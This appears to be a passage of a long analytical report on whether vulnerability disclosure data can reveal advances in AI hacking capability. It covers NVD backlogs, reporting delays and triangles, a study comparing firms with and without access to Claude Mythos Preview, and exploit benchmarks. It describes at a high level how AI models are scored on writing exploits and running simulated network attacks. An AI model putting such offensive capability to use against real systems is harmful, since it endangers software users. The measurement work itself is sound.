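The NVD's staff used to analyse every CVE record, adding a severity score and a list of affected products. They have had a large backlog since early 2024. NIST (2026), the US standards institute that runs the database, says its staff analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still could not keep up. ITPro's *The CVE system isn't working* describes a study of 1,552 open-source flaws disclosed that year. The NVD had not scored 64% of them. The average delay was more than six weeks, and some delays reached 50 weeks.

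On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every reported software flaw. It now prioritises flaws that attackers are already using and flaws in software that the federal government uses or that is classed as critical under a US executive order, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026). NIST moved the backlog of records from before March to the category "Not Scheduled", and it no longer routinely adds its own score when the issuer has provided one.

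The change came eight days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so an analyst who compares NVD scores from before and after the announcement is also comparing two scoring policies. The policy may change again, since *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by August NIST was asking the public how to modernise the database. This is another reason to use issuers' own scores.

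### What a delay does to the count

The effect of the delay on a monthly count follows from a simple formula:

P(t) = w₀·D(t) + w₁·D(t − 1) + w₂·D(t − 2) + …

Here P(t) is the number of flaws published in month t, D(t) is the number discovered in that month, and wₖ is the share of flaws published k months after discovery. The shares add up to less than 1 if some flaws are never published.

Suppose 20% of flaws become public in the month they are discovered, 30% a month later and 50% two months later. Discoveries hold steady at 100 a month, then double to 200 in April.

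| Month | Discovered | Published from this month's finds | From last month's | From two months ago | Total published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 100 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| April | 200 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 120 |
| May | 200 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 150 |
| June | 200 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 200 |

An analyst who sets an alarm at 160 published flaws won't notice the doubling until June, two months late. An alarm at 140 would go off in May, but it would also cause more false alarms because real CVE counts vary so much. With delays like those at the Zero Day Initiative, the count would barely move for the first three months.

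If discoveries grow steadily and each flaw is published after the same delay, the published count grows at the same rate as discoveries but stays below them. For example, if discoveries grew by about 16% a month, as CVE records did in 2026, and every flaw took three months to publish, the number of flaws discovered in October would be 1.16³, or about 1.56, times the number published that month.

A surge also makes the delay look shorter than it is. In the example, the average delay among published flaws falls from 1.3 months in March to 1.1 months in April, although nobody is working any faster. The April figure is lower because it includes the new finds that became public quickly but not the slower ones. If reports to the Zero Day Initiative surged in 2026, its steady median could hide a slight slowdown.

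### Correcting for flaws not yet published

Epidemiologists have the same problem with cases that doctors report late, and insurers have it with late claims. They use a table called a reporting triangle, with a row for each month of discovery and a column for each length of delay. The most recent rows are incomplete, which gives the known figures their triangular shape. At the end of April, the example looks like this:

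| Month of discovery | Published in the same month | One month later | Two months later | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| February | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| March | 20 | 30 | ? | 100 |
| April | 40 | ? | ? | 200 |

In the complete rows, 20% of flaws become public in the month of discovery. The 40 flaws already published from April therefore suggest a total of 40 / 0.2 = 200, so the analyst spots the doubling in April instead of June.

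The estimate is less certain than a complete count. Under a Poisson model, the 40 flaws have a standard error of about 6, and dividing by 0.2 gives a standard error of about 32 for the total. If only 2% of flaws became public in the first month, the analyst would have about four, and the estimate would be 200 plus or minus 100. The correction is therefore least precise when delays are long and the early count misses the most flaws.

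It also requires a starting date for each flaw. A CVE record normally gives its reservation and publication dates but not the date the flaw was discovered. The Zero Day Initiative publishes the date of each report, which is nearly as good as a discovery date, so an analyst could build a triangle from its advisories but not from the CVE catalogue as a whole.

The method fails if the delay changes. Suppose discoveries stay at 100 in April, but vendors start publishing 40% of flaws in the month they are discovered instead of 20%. The first column again contains 40, and the analyst wrongly concludes that discoveries have doubled. If discoveries double while the share published in the same month falls to 10%, the first column contains 20 as usual and the analyst misses the increase.

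Anthropic will soon shorten the time it gives maintainers before it discloses the details of a flaw. For flaws reported before 2027, they get 90 days. For those reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or less if a patch comes out sooner. Maintainers who are making progress on a fix may get another 14 days.

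Suppose Anthropic reports 300 severe flaws every month and each becomes public exactly at the limit. Flaws reported in November 2026 and January 2027 would all become public in February 2027, and those reported in December and February would become public in March. The public count would double to 600 in each of those two months and return to 300 in April, without any change in discoveries. In practice, early patches and extensions would make the increase less sharp.

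An analyst who knows the policy can start a new triangle for reports sent from January. Unannounced changes are harder to handle. If Chrome keeps fixing AI-credited reports faster than other reports and receives more of them, its average delay will shrink even if no rule changes.

### Revised figures and different definitions

Published counts also change. Security records, like economic statistics, have data vintages, which are the versions available on given dates. Epoch AI first put the highest monthly number of severe CVE records for its 21 organisations before the Mythos announcement at about 440. It later revised this to about 490, because people score and amend records after publication. With this revision, July's figure of about 2,500 was 5.1 times the previous record rather than 5.7 times.

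That comparison may now understate the surge, because the July figure was still new and could rise as well. A fairer method is to compare each month's figure at the same age, such as 30 days after the month ended.

Published totals for January 2026 show why an analyst should also check definitions. Gamblin counted 4,283 CVE records, using data up to 30 April. Lbath and colleagues counted 4,302 in the list as it stood on 31 October. Both used the official CVE List, so the 19 additional records probably come from a revision, though the researchers may also have filtered the list slightly differently.

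Greig reported on 30 September that Google's total for the same month was 5,045. Revisions can't explain a gap of more than 700, since the CVE List's January total changed by only about 19 between April and October. Google must have used a different definition. Greig doesn't say how it differed, but Google may have included flaws without a CVE record or dated flaws differently.

Definitions also affect when a total crosses a threshold. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVE records for the year on the afternoon of 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. At October's pace of about 550 records a day, CVE.ICU would have needed about four more days to reach 100,000.

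MITRE has acknowledged that 87% of its recent CVE records have inaccurate publication timestamps, and it plans to retire the system responsible in 2027 (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). MITRE issued only about 6% of all records in early 2026, so the effect on the catalogue's total is probably small, but the errors could seriously affect measurements of MITRE's delays.

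The CVE Program corrected the dates of about 27,000 older records in September 2024. In the second half of February 2026, it modified many more to make their date formats consistent. A chart of record updates would show a burst unrelated to AI that month, weeks before the Mythos announcement.

The CVE Program issues a complete copy of its list every night and keeps a history of the changes, so analysts can reconstruct the count as it stood on a given day. They should test security indicators on these old copies, because the corrected data contain information that nobody had at the time.

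### Finds that stay hidden

By early June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws, most of which were still undisclosed. That total was over twenty times the highest monthly count of severe records that Epoch AI's 21 organisations had published before the Mythos announcement.

Outsiders can follow one part of this hidden work, Anthropic's search of open-source software. By late May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. Anthropic (2026) tracks what happens to such finds on a public dashboard. A post on the security site Openwall (2026) preserves the figures for 22 May, so readers can compare two versions of the figures.

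| Anthropic's open-source finds | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

By November the dashboard also listed 37,966 candidates, possible flaws that Claude models had flagged before anyone checked them. Maintainers and issuers had assigned only 230 CVE records. An outsider watching the CVE catalogue would have seen fewer than 5% of the reported flaws, and some of the assigned records were not yet public.

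Some of the missing flaws will appear as their 90 days run out, but others may never get a record. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic said in May that maintainers fix some flaws without publishing an advisory. Anthropic was using Claude to look for these silent fixes, so its count of patches was probably too low.

A reporting triangle can allow for ordinary delays by using how long similar flaws took to be reported in the past, but it can't reveal a new kind of find that its discoverers keep secret. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) doesn't name the algorithms or describe the methods. The companies had told the US government before the announcement.

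Counts of published flaws could not have included these weaknesses before the announcement. It's also unclear how they would be counted afterwards, since a weak algorithm can affect thousands of products and might lead to one CVE record, hundreds or none.

The one public hint came on 2 December, when, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer encryption standards. A careful reader might have suspected a discovery three days before it was announced, but the warning was hard to interpret at the time because US agencies had been recommending the switch for years to guard against future quantum computers.

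### Sources that appear earlier

The reservation date often has little to do with the date of discovery, so it doesn't reliably correct for the reporting delay, even though it usually comes before publication. Jericho (2022) explains in *CVE ID Created Date != Much of Anything* that MITRE used to give large issuers a pool of identifiers at the start of the year, so an identifier created in January could be assigned to a flaw found in December. By 2022 MITRE had mostly moved to supplying identifiers on demand, but Jericho expected busy vendors to keep requesting a few in advance.

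In 2022, several journalists misread a date on MITRE's website and reported that Adobe had known about a critical flaw since at least 27 January. As Jericho points out, the date only showed when MITRE had created the identifier. A vendor may also have known about a flaw for longer than the date suggests, since it may work on the flaw for weeks before reserving an identifier.

A reserved identifier also reveals almost nothing about the flaw. Plugin Vulnerabilities' *CVE Rule Allows MITRE to Hide When They Are Failing* (2025) describes a flaw that attackers were already trying to exploit while its CVE entry was still empty. An unusual rise in reservations by one issuer might be worth investigating, but the issuer may just be reserving identifiers for later use.

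Anthropic's dashboard is more informative because it includes a ledger of finds that are still secret. For each find, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the flaw's details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but changing one character of the details would produce a different hash. When Anthropic publishes the flaw, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the one in the ledger. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November.

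The hash in a ledger entry shows that Anthropic had written down the details of a flaw by the time the entry appeared, but not that the flaw is real. The dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day the hash went online. Outsiders who want independent proof of the timing therefore need to save their own copies of the ledger.

The dashboard's totals are harder to use as a measure of capability. Anthropic says it paces its reports to what maintainers can handle, so the number of reports could level off while the models keep improving. The number of candidates is a closer measure of what the models find, but it includes false alarms and depends on how much code Anthropic scans. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed. That rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic gives priority to the most severe ones.

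The totals can also fall. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of them were lower in November than in October, partly because many reported finds turned out to be duplicates of other finds by Anthropic. The dashboard was still new on 22 May, more than six weeks after the Mythos announcement, so it couldn't have provided early warning of that model. It could be useful for the next model if Anthropic keeps updating it.

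Project Zero, a Google team that searches for zero-days, offers a smaller but cleaner series. Under its policy in *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), it publishes a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice gives the vendor, product, report date and disclosure deadline, but no technical details. It appears about three months sooner than a typical Zero Day Initiative release.

According to Lbath and colleagues, Project Zero reported 376 flaws from 2019 to 2021, or about ten a month, and vendors fixed 93% of them. If monthly reports followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of ten, only about 0.3% of months would have 20 or more by chance, so an analyst could detect a doubling quickly even in this small series. The analyst would still have to find out whether the increase came from better tools, more staff or an easier target.

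Counts of incoming reports, such as GitHub's weekly figures, cover far more software and can be published before the bugs are fixed. They would probably be the best early source if GitHub published them regularly, but so far it has mostly released them in occasional blog posts.

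## Separating capability from access, effort and incentives

Even after an analyst has allowed for delays and revisions, a real rise in the number of flaws found can have causes other than better AI. Each cause should leave a different pattern in the data.

| Possible cause | Pattern it would leave |
|---|---|
| Better models | More flaws for the same searching, including in code that earlier models had already scanned |
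| More people looking | More finders, fewer flaws per finder and more duplicate reports |
| Wider access to existing models | A rise that begins when access opens, among the people who gain it |
| More computing | More flaws, but each one costs more to find |
| More software, or worse code | Mostly recent flaws, in new projects or newly written lines |
| Changed payments | A change at one bounty programme when its rules change |
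| Safeguards that block security work | Few finds by the public while private tests improve, then a jump when the developer loosens the rules |
| Depletion | Fewer flaws, and younger ones, in code that people have searched heavily |

Several of these causes were probably at work in 2026, and effort is a strong candidate. Open Source Security's *given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow* (2026) reports that people who search with language models find vulnerabilities everywhere they look, in large and small projects, even with bad models. If so, the number of flaws found depends heavily on how much code people search.

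AI-assisted security reports became much better between 2025 and 2026, as Prossimo, a project that promotes memory-safe software, also observed. More searching with the same tools doesn't explain this improvement, because it would have produced more reports of the same quality.

The amount of computing can increase even if budgets don't. Lbath and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that two years after a given level of AI performance debuts, its price is falling by a factor of 4.7 a year. At that rate, a company with a constant budget could scan nearly five times as much code the next year with an equally capable model.

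AI may also be adding flaws. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) warns that new code is arriving faster than security teams can handle. New flaws can't explain the rise in severe bugs at least ten years old, which predate AI-written code. They could still explain part of the total, because researchers know the age of few bugs outside the Linux kernel.

A change in payments, such as curl's, affects one programme and can't explain a rise across most large issuers. Model safeguards usually reduce the number of flaws found. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that the public versions of the leading US models restrict high-risk security work, and that Anthropic and OpenAI offer less restricted versions only to professionals they have vetted. If either company vetted thousands more people, the number of flaws found would probably jump without any new model.

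### Two models on the same browser

Capability is hard to separate from access, effort and incentives even within one project, such as Firefox. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that by early March 2026 Mozilla had fixed 22 flaws, 14 of them high-severity, that Anthropic had found with an earlier Claude model. Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 in the same browser, about twelve times as many.

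Besides changing the model, Mozilla had built a pipeline in which the AI writes and runs its own tests to check each suspected flaw, according to The Decoder. Mozilla fixed 423 security issues in April, compared with a previous record of 76 in March. Mythos Preview found the 271 bugs and about a third of another 111 that Mozilla found internally, or roughly 308 in total.

That leaves about 115 fixes from other sources, which would have been a record on their own. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits other AI models. So the pipeline, the other models and the extra attention probably mattered too, although Mythos Preview found most of the flaws. To measure Mythos Preview's contribution properly, Mozilla would have to run both models through the same pipeline, on the same version of Firefox and with the same budget.

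### When the flaws start to run out

Depletion works against an indicator because it lowers the count while AI improves. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws and a model finds 20% of the remaining ones each quarter. If developers fix everything it finds and add no new flaws, the model finds 200 flaws, then 160, 128 and 102. About 410 are left. A new model that finds 30% of the remaining flaws per quarter then takes over and finds

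410 × 0.30 = 123.

The new model is 50% better than the old one, yet it finds far fewer flaws than the old one did in the first quarter. In the new model's place, the old one would have found 82, so an analyst could see the improvement only by running both on the same code.

Stenberg (2026) proposes a way to tell whether a project is running out of flaws. If tools have found nearly all the old flaws, newly reported ones should be very young and developers should have fewer bugs to fix. Both measures are necessary because a lot of bad new code would also lower the average age of flaws, but would increase the number of fixes. At the end of April, neither the age of curl's vulnerabilities nor its number of bug fixes had begun to fall.

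Lbath and colleagues cite one earlier study that found no clear depletion in mature software and another that found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits. Mythos Preview later found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, so the decline may partly have reflected what human auditors could find rather than what was left.

Some practitioners expect the surge of 2026 to end once AI has searched through existing code. Lbath and colleagues saw no sign of this by October, either in the monthly totals or in the ages of the bugs they could date. When counts do fall, that alone won't show that AI progress has slowed.

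### A comparison of firms with and without access

The best evidence on the effect of access comes from Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, who compared 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. The Glasswing firms are the eleven launch partners, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models in September 2025, so none of the Chinese firms could join Glasswing.

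The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much Glasswing firms changed after April with how much Chinese firms changed. Looking only at Glasswing firms before and after April would mix the effect of access with everything else that changed in 2026, such as greater public interest in AI bug-hunting. Comparing the two groups only after April would mix the effect of access with permanent differences between the firms.

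Mosk's averages are enough for a rough version. A Glasswing firm disclosed about 29 vulnerabilities a month before it had access and 116 afterwards, or 4.0 times as many. The Chinese firms together went from 157 a month to 193, or 1.2 times as many. Dividing one increase by the other gives

(115.5 / 29.2) / (192.7 / 157.2) ≈ 3.2.

Glasswing firms disclosed about three times as many vulnerabilities as they would have if their disclosures had grown at the same rate as those of Chinese firms. This ratio measures the effect of access only if both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same percentage rate without it, which nobody can observe.

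Mosk's main estimate comes from a regression:

log(1 + Nᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β·(Glasswingᵢ × Postₜ) + εᵢₜ.

Here Nᵢₜ is the number of vulnerabilities that firm i published in month t, αᵢ accounts for each firm's usual level, and δₜ accounts for whatever affected all firms that month. Glasswingᵢ × Postₜ equals 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it officially gained access, and 0 otherwise. The last term, εᵢₜ, is the remaining random variation. The effect of access is β, which Mosk estimates at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, Mosk describes this as an increase of about 120%.

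The regression gives a smaller effect than the rough calculation partly because it counts every firm equally. CrowdStrike, which before the launch published about one vulnerability a year, has the same weight as Microsoft, which published about 100 a month.

Mosk adds 1 before taking the logarithm because many firms publish nothing in a given month. Adding 1 also distorts the result, because a rise from 0 to 1 then counts exactly as much as a rise from 100 to 201. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, show that such estimates shouldn't be read as percentages when the outcome can be zero, and suggest Poisson regression as one alternative. Mosk's Poisson version gives 1.136, or 3.1 times as many disclosures, close to the rough calculation. This figure is more useful for tracking a total count, because large firms contribute most of the total.

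Mosk also ran the regression with the launch date moved a year earlier, when there should have been no effect. The estimate was −0.034, well within its margin of error. Letting Glasswing firms follow their own upward trend since January 2024 reduced the main estimate only to 0.687, so steady growth that was already under way explains little of it.

### What kinds of flaws, and who found them

If AI mainly did what fuzzers do, the increase should have been concentrated in memory-safety flaws, which usually make a program crash and are easy to confirm automatically. Mosk repeated the regression for different types:

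| Type of vulnerability | Estimate (β) | Approximate increase |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.784 | 120% |
| Memory-safety flaws | 0.642 | 90% |
| All other flaws | 0.768 | 115% |
| Flaws no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks | 0.720 | 105% |
| High-impact flaws | 0.919 | 150% |
| Flaws exploitable remotely without an account | 0.747 | 110% |
| Flaws present in many releases | 0.580 | 80% |

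The margins of error are too wide to rank the types, but every type clearly increased. Counting only crashes would have missed much of this increase. Flaws present in many releases also increased, which suggests that new code was not the main cause, though the number of releases is only a rough guide to a flaw's age.

The firms' own teams found about 4 of the published vulnerabilities per firm each month before they had access to the model and 32 afterwards. This eightfold rise is the strongest evidence that the firms were using the model to discover flaws, since processing outsiders' reports faster would not increase the number they found themselves.

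Discoveries by outsiders also rose, from about 18 to 54 a month per firm, and accounted for more of the total increase than internal discoveries did. Some of these outsiders may have worked for Anthropic or another Glasswing firm. But discoveries by people with no stated affiliation tripled, from 11 to 33 a month, and independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview. The estimate of 0.784 therefore includes discoveries that people made without Mythos Preview. These people may have used public models, or the publicity around Glasswing may have drawn them to these firms' products.

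The firms don't seem to have been clearing a backlog of old reports. The median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22. The number of records published within three months of reservation rose sharply, while the number published later barely changed. A firm might wait until a fix is ready before reserving an identifier, so the shorter gap doesn't prove that firms published flaws sooner after finding them. Mosk found no sign that the firms became slower at fixing flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative.

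### A rise before the announcement

Disclosures by Glasswing firms nearly doubled in March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Mosk estimated the gap between Glasswing firms and the comparison group for each month, with February set to zero. The gap was 0.36 in March, when launch partners were already using the model, 0.24 and 0.52 in the first two months of official access, and between 0.48 and 1.06 after that.

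The March figure fits early access, but an outsider would have had trouble recognising this at the time. The monthly estimates had ranged from −0.48 to 0.03 between October and January, so a movement of 0.36 was not unusual. An analyst would also have needed to know which firms to watch, and Anthropic hadn't yet named them. The main regression probably understates the effect slightly because it treats March as a month without access.

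### Effects on outside researchers and attackers

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with at least one vulnerability in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities in that code than the other researchers did, after allowing for their usual output. They reported about 2.4 times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors, and were just as likely to remain active.

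The effect on each person was small, at about one fewer vulnerability in Glasswing code every two years among researchers who had done most of their work there. Some of the decline may have started earlier, because the researchers were already focusing less on Glasswing code in 2025.

The shift can distort an indicator by raising the count at firms that have no new tools. An analyst might conclude that AI had improved everywhere, when some human researchers had simply moved. The shift would also make the gap between firms with and without access look smaller than it was.

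Attackers didn't exploit noticeably more vulnerabilities in Glasswing firms' products after the launch. Of the vulnerabilities these firms published each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months, both before and after the launch. As the number of disclosures grew, the share exploited fell. The share exploited within a month of disclosure was 1.4% before the launch, and it fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms.

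The steady number suggests that the additional flaws were mostly ones attackers weren't using, so the falling share doesn't necessarily mean defenders did better. Mosk treats the decline as only suggestive because the calculated margin of error may be too small with just 13 Glasswing firms. Exploitation is also rare, so the data rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

### How far to trust the estimate

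The treated group has only 13 firms, so one or two could account for the result. Mosk left out each firm in turn, and the estimate stayed between 0.691 and 0.872. Mosk also calculated the margin of error in twelve ways, most of them designed for small treated groups, and eleven of the resulting ranges exclude zero. This is fairly strong evidence that there is an effect, but its size is uncertain. The standard range runs from 0.38 to 1.19, or about 1.5 to 3.3 times as many disclosures.

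Selection is a bigger problem. Anthropic chose large US companies whose products much of the world depends on, with security teams ready to use the model. The average Chinese firm in the sample disclosed fewer than one vulnerability a month, and five firms, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, accounted for about two thirds of the Chinese total. Restricting the comparison to 27 well-known Chinese technology firms lowers the estimated increase from about 120% to about 90%.

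China also has different disclosure rules. Since 2021, vendors there have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not share details with foreign organisations other than the vendor. These rules don't bias the estimate if they stay constant, but tightening them in April 2026 would have made Glasswing firms look better by comparison. Mosk found no sign that this happened. Records that Chinese vendors issued themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month, and more independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products.

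The Chinese counts still depend heavily on one issuer, VulDB, which catalogues flaws in other companies' products. It assigned 172 identifiers for Chinese products in April, 85 in May, 34 in June and 18 in July, and the number recovered in August. This dip probably exaggerated the gap for part of the summer, especially in the Poisson estimate.

The comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel, gives a much smaller estimate of 0.339, or about 40%, with a margin of error that just includes zero. This comparison ends in May because some of these firms may have gained access in June. Mosk's comparison with Chinese firms also shows a smaller effect in April and May, so the shorter period explains part of the difference. Anthropic never named the 40 or so additional organisations it admitted at launch, so some of the 26 may have had access from the start, which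 would make the estimate too low.

The two comparisons also involve different rival tools. On ExploitBench, a US government test of how well models write exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2. The best public US models available by the end of May scored about 40, and GLM-5.2, one of the strongest Chinese models of the period, scored 21.4. Firms in the non-Chinese group could use the public US models, but Chinese firms could not, so the gap between Glasswing and Chinese firms should be larger.

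Mosk tried to separate the effect of the restricted Mythos Preview from that of the older, public Claude Opus 4.6 by adding a second term for Glasswing firms from February, when Opus 4.6 came out. The estimate for Mythos Preview fell from 0.784 to 0.486, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 0.452. The Opus 4.6 estimate may overstate the older model's contribution because it also includes the March rise, when partners already had Mythos Preview. In the Poisson version, Mythos Preview accounts for nearly all of the effect (1.035, against 0.179 for Opus 4.6).

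### Access is easier to measure than capability

Mosk's study estimates the effect of giving certain firms Mythos Preview, compared with firms that had other tools. It doesn't measure how much AI had improved. If Anthropic had kept the model to itself, the model would have been just as capable, but the estimated effect would have been zero. The estimate could also have been large without any new capability if Anthropic had given an old model to firms that had never used AI.

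Access also came with usage credits and a public commitment to look for flaws, so the estimate combines the effects of a better model, cheaper computing and more effort. The version that controls for Opus 4.6 comes closest to isolating the model's effect because it compares what the same firms disclosed after each release, but it can't remove the effect of the credits.

Even this limited comparison was possible only because Anthropic published the names of its main partners and the launch date. It didn't name the roughly 150 organisations that joined in June, so Mosk could no longer tell which other non-Chinese firms had the model. If a developer quietly gave its next model to unnamed customers, an outsider could see disclosures rise but wouldn't know which firms to compare.

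When a model reaches the general public, analysts can look at who is finding flaws. First-time finders received 70% of 2026 credits, reversing several years of decline in their share. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that people without a track record can now find vulnerabilities as public and downloadable models improve.

Mosk's data show the same pattern among outsiders who searched Glasswing firms' products. The number of vulnerabilities found only by people who had no credits in 2024 quadrupled, while the number involving someone with a credit that year roughly doubled. Greater interest alone could have brought in newcomers, but without better tools many of their reports would probably have been wrong, as many of those sent to curl in 2025 were. More newcomers and better reports together suggest wider access to capable models.

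The share of first-time finders is only a rough measure of access. Experienced researchers can look like newcomers if they start using a new name or if their earlier finds appeared only in a vendor's own advisories. If Microsoft began naming finders in its CVE records, some of its regular contributors would count as first-time finders that month.

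## Whether field data moved before the benchmarks

Field data has sometimes changed a few weeks before developers published the matching benchmark scores, but it hasn't yet given outsiders a clear early warning of a more capable model. It was most useful in early 2026, when reports of real flaws showed what people could do with models already on sale. By then, several public benchmarks could no longer distinguish the best models.

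Developers can test a model before others use it. Field data therefore shows an improvement before benchmarks do only if people use the model before its scores are published, if the benchmark is too easy or too badly run to detect the improvement, or if someone builds tools that bring out abilities the testers never saw.

### What the main benchmarks measure

CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger known flaws, using 1,507 of them from 188 software projects. The model gets a description of a flaw and has to write an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the patched one. This is easier than discovering a flaw, because the description shows roughly what the flaw is. Even so, *CyberGym* (2025) reports that the test runs accidentally uncovered 10 unknown flaws and 17 incomplete fixes.

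Two benchmarks from May 2026 test the next stage, turning a flaw into an attack. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It divides an attack into 16 steps, which range from reaching the faulty line to crashing V8, reading its memory and running the attacker's own code. The model is given the patch, which shows where the flaw was, and V8's normal defences stay on. A program checks each step. For example, it tests whether the model can read memory by placing a random number there and checking that the model returns it.

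*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers 898 flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The model is given an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into a working exploit. To show that the exploit works, the model must retrieve a secret text. A second AI then checks that it used the intended flaw rather than an easier one. The standard defences are turned off in the main results.

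The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures AI models' hacking ability in three ways. First, it gives them capture-the-flag hacking puzzles at four levels of difficulty. Second, it has them carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Third, it estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate is 16 minutes.

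### How Mythos Preview scored, and what came after

| Test | Claude Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 83.1% | Claude Opus 4.6: 66.6%, later corrected to 74% |
| ExploitBench | 57.2% | GPT-5.5: 40.7%; Claude Opus 4.8: 38.1% |
| ExploitGym | 157 of 898 | GPT-5.5: 120; Claude Opus 4.6: 15 |
| AISI's expert-level exercises | 73% | No model solved any before April 2025 |
| AISI's 32-step attack | Completed in 3 of 10 runs | Claude Opus 4.6: never completed |

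*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym in Anthropic's tests, against 66.6% for the model it was compared with. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives a corrected figure of 74% for the lower score. If Mythos Preview's own score needs no correction, the gap shrinks from 16.5 points to about 9, so the first published comparison made the improvement look almost twice as large as it was.

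ExploitGym scores look low partly because some of the flaws in the set can't be exploited under the default settings. Its developers told Epoch AI that 60 to 70% can be. If 65% are exploitable, Mythos Preview solved about 27% of those. It did not lead on kernel flaws, where it exploited 12 and GPT-5.5 exploited 22.

The difference was sharper on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview was able to run its own code by exploiting 18 of the 41 flaws. Of eight public models, only GPT-5.5 did this, on one flaw and only when it used OpenAI's command-line tool.

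Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 runs, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports that the model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. This average is better evidence of an improvement because it uses every run.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (uncertainty range 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The index is the best benchmark evidence that Mythos Preview was a jump in capability, at least in writing exploits.

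Scores have continued to rise. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, did modestly better than Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, it finished 36.7% of runs, up from 29.2%. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across its internal tests. When British and US government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open release at the end of July, the leading US models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If the evaluators used the same scoring as before, that is 19 points above Mythos Preview's score.

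### Five episodes side by side

Lbath and colleagues provide most of the dates for comparing benchmarks with real software. They rate AI systems by how much work a human still has to do, and they credit a system with a level only if most of its results turn out to be correct. In early 2024, models carried out single steps that people specified. Later that year, agents began to plan the whole task but still needed a person to set up each target or help when they got stuck. By mid-2025, agents could find and confirm flaws in a given program without help.

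Each level's date is the publication date of the first source that documents it, so the system may have had the ability for months by then.

| Episode | First benchmark evidence | First field evidence | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents find unknown flaws | November 2024 | October 2024 | Field data, by about a month |
| Agents find flaws without help | April 2025: a model solves an expert-level exercise | June 2025: XBOW's bounty reports | Benchmark, by about two months |
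| Maintainers receive many good reports | 5 February 2026: scores of Claude Opus 4.6 | 27 January 2026: twelve flaws in OpenSSL | Field data, by nine days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026: CyberGym score | March 2026: partners disclose more flaws | Field data, by up to five weeks |
| Open-weight models approach Mythos Preview | September 2026: exploit comparison | October 2026: accurate reports on real code | Benchmark, by about a month |

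Field data came first in three of the five episodes. But the table uses the earliest trace visible in hindsight, which favours field data. An observer at the time would have had to notice the trace among many others and work out what caused it.

### The first finds, 2024 and 2025

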